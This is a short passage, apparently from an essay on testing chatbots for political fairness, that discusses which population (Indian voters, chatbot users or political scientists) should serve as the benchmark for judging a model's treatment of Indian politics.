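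But somebody would still have to choose the population. For the India question, it could be Indian voters, everyone who uses the chatbot, or political scientists around the world. Indian voters have the strongest claim if the test is meant to show whether a chatbot treats Indian politics fairly. A tester can publish results for several populations, but a company training one model, or an agency deciding whether to buy it, will have to give some populations more weight than others.
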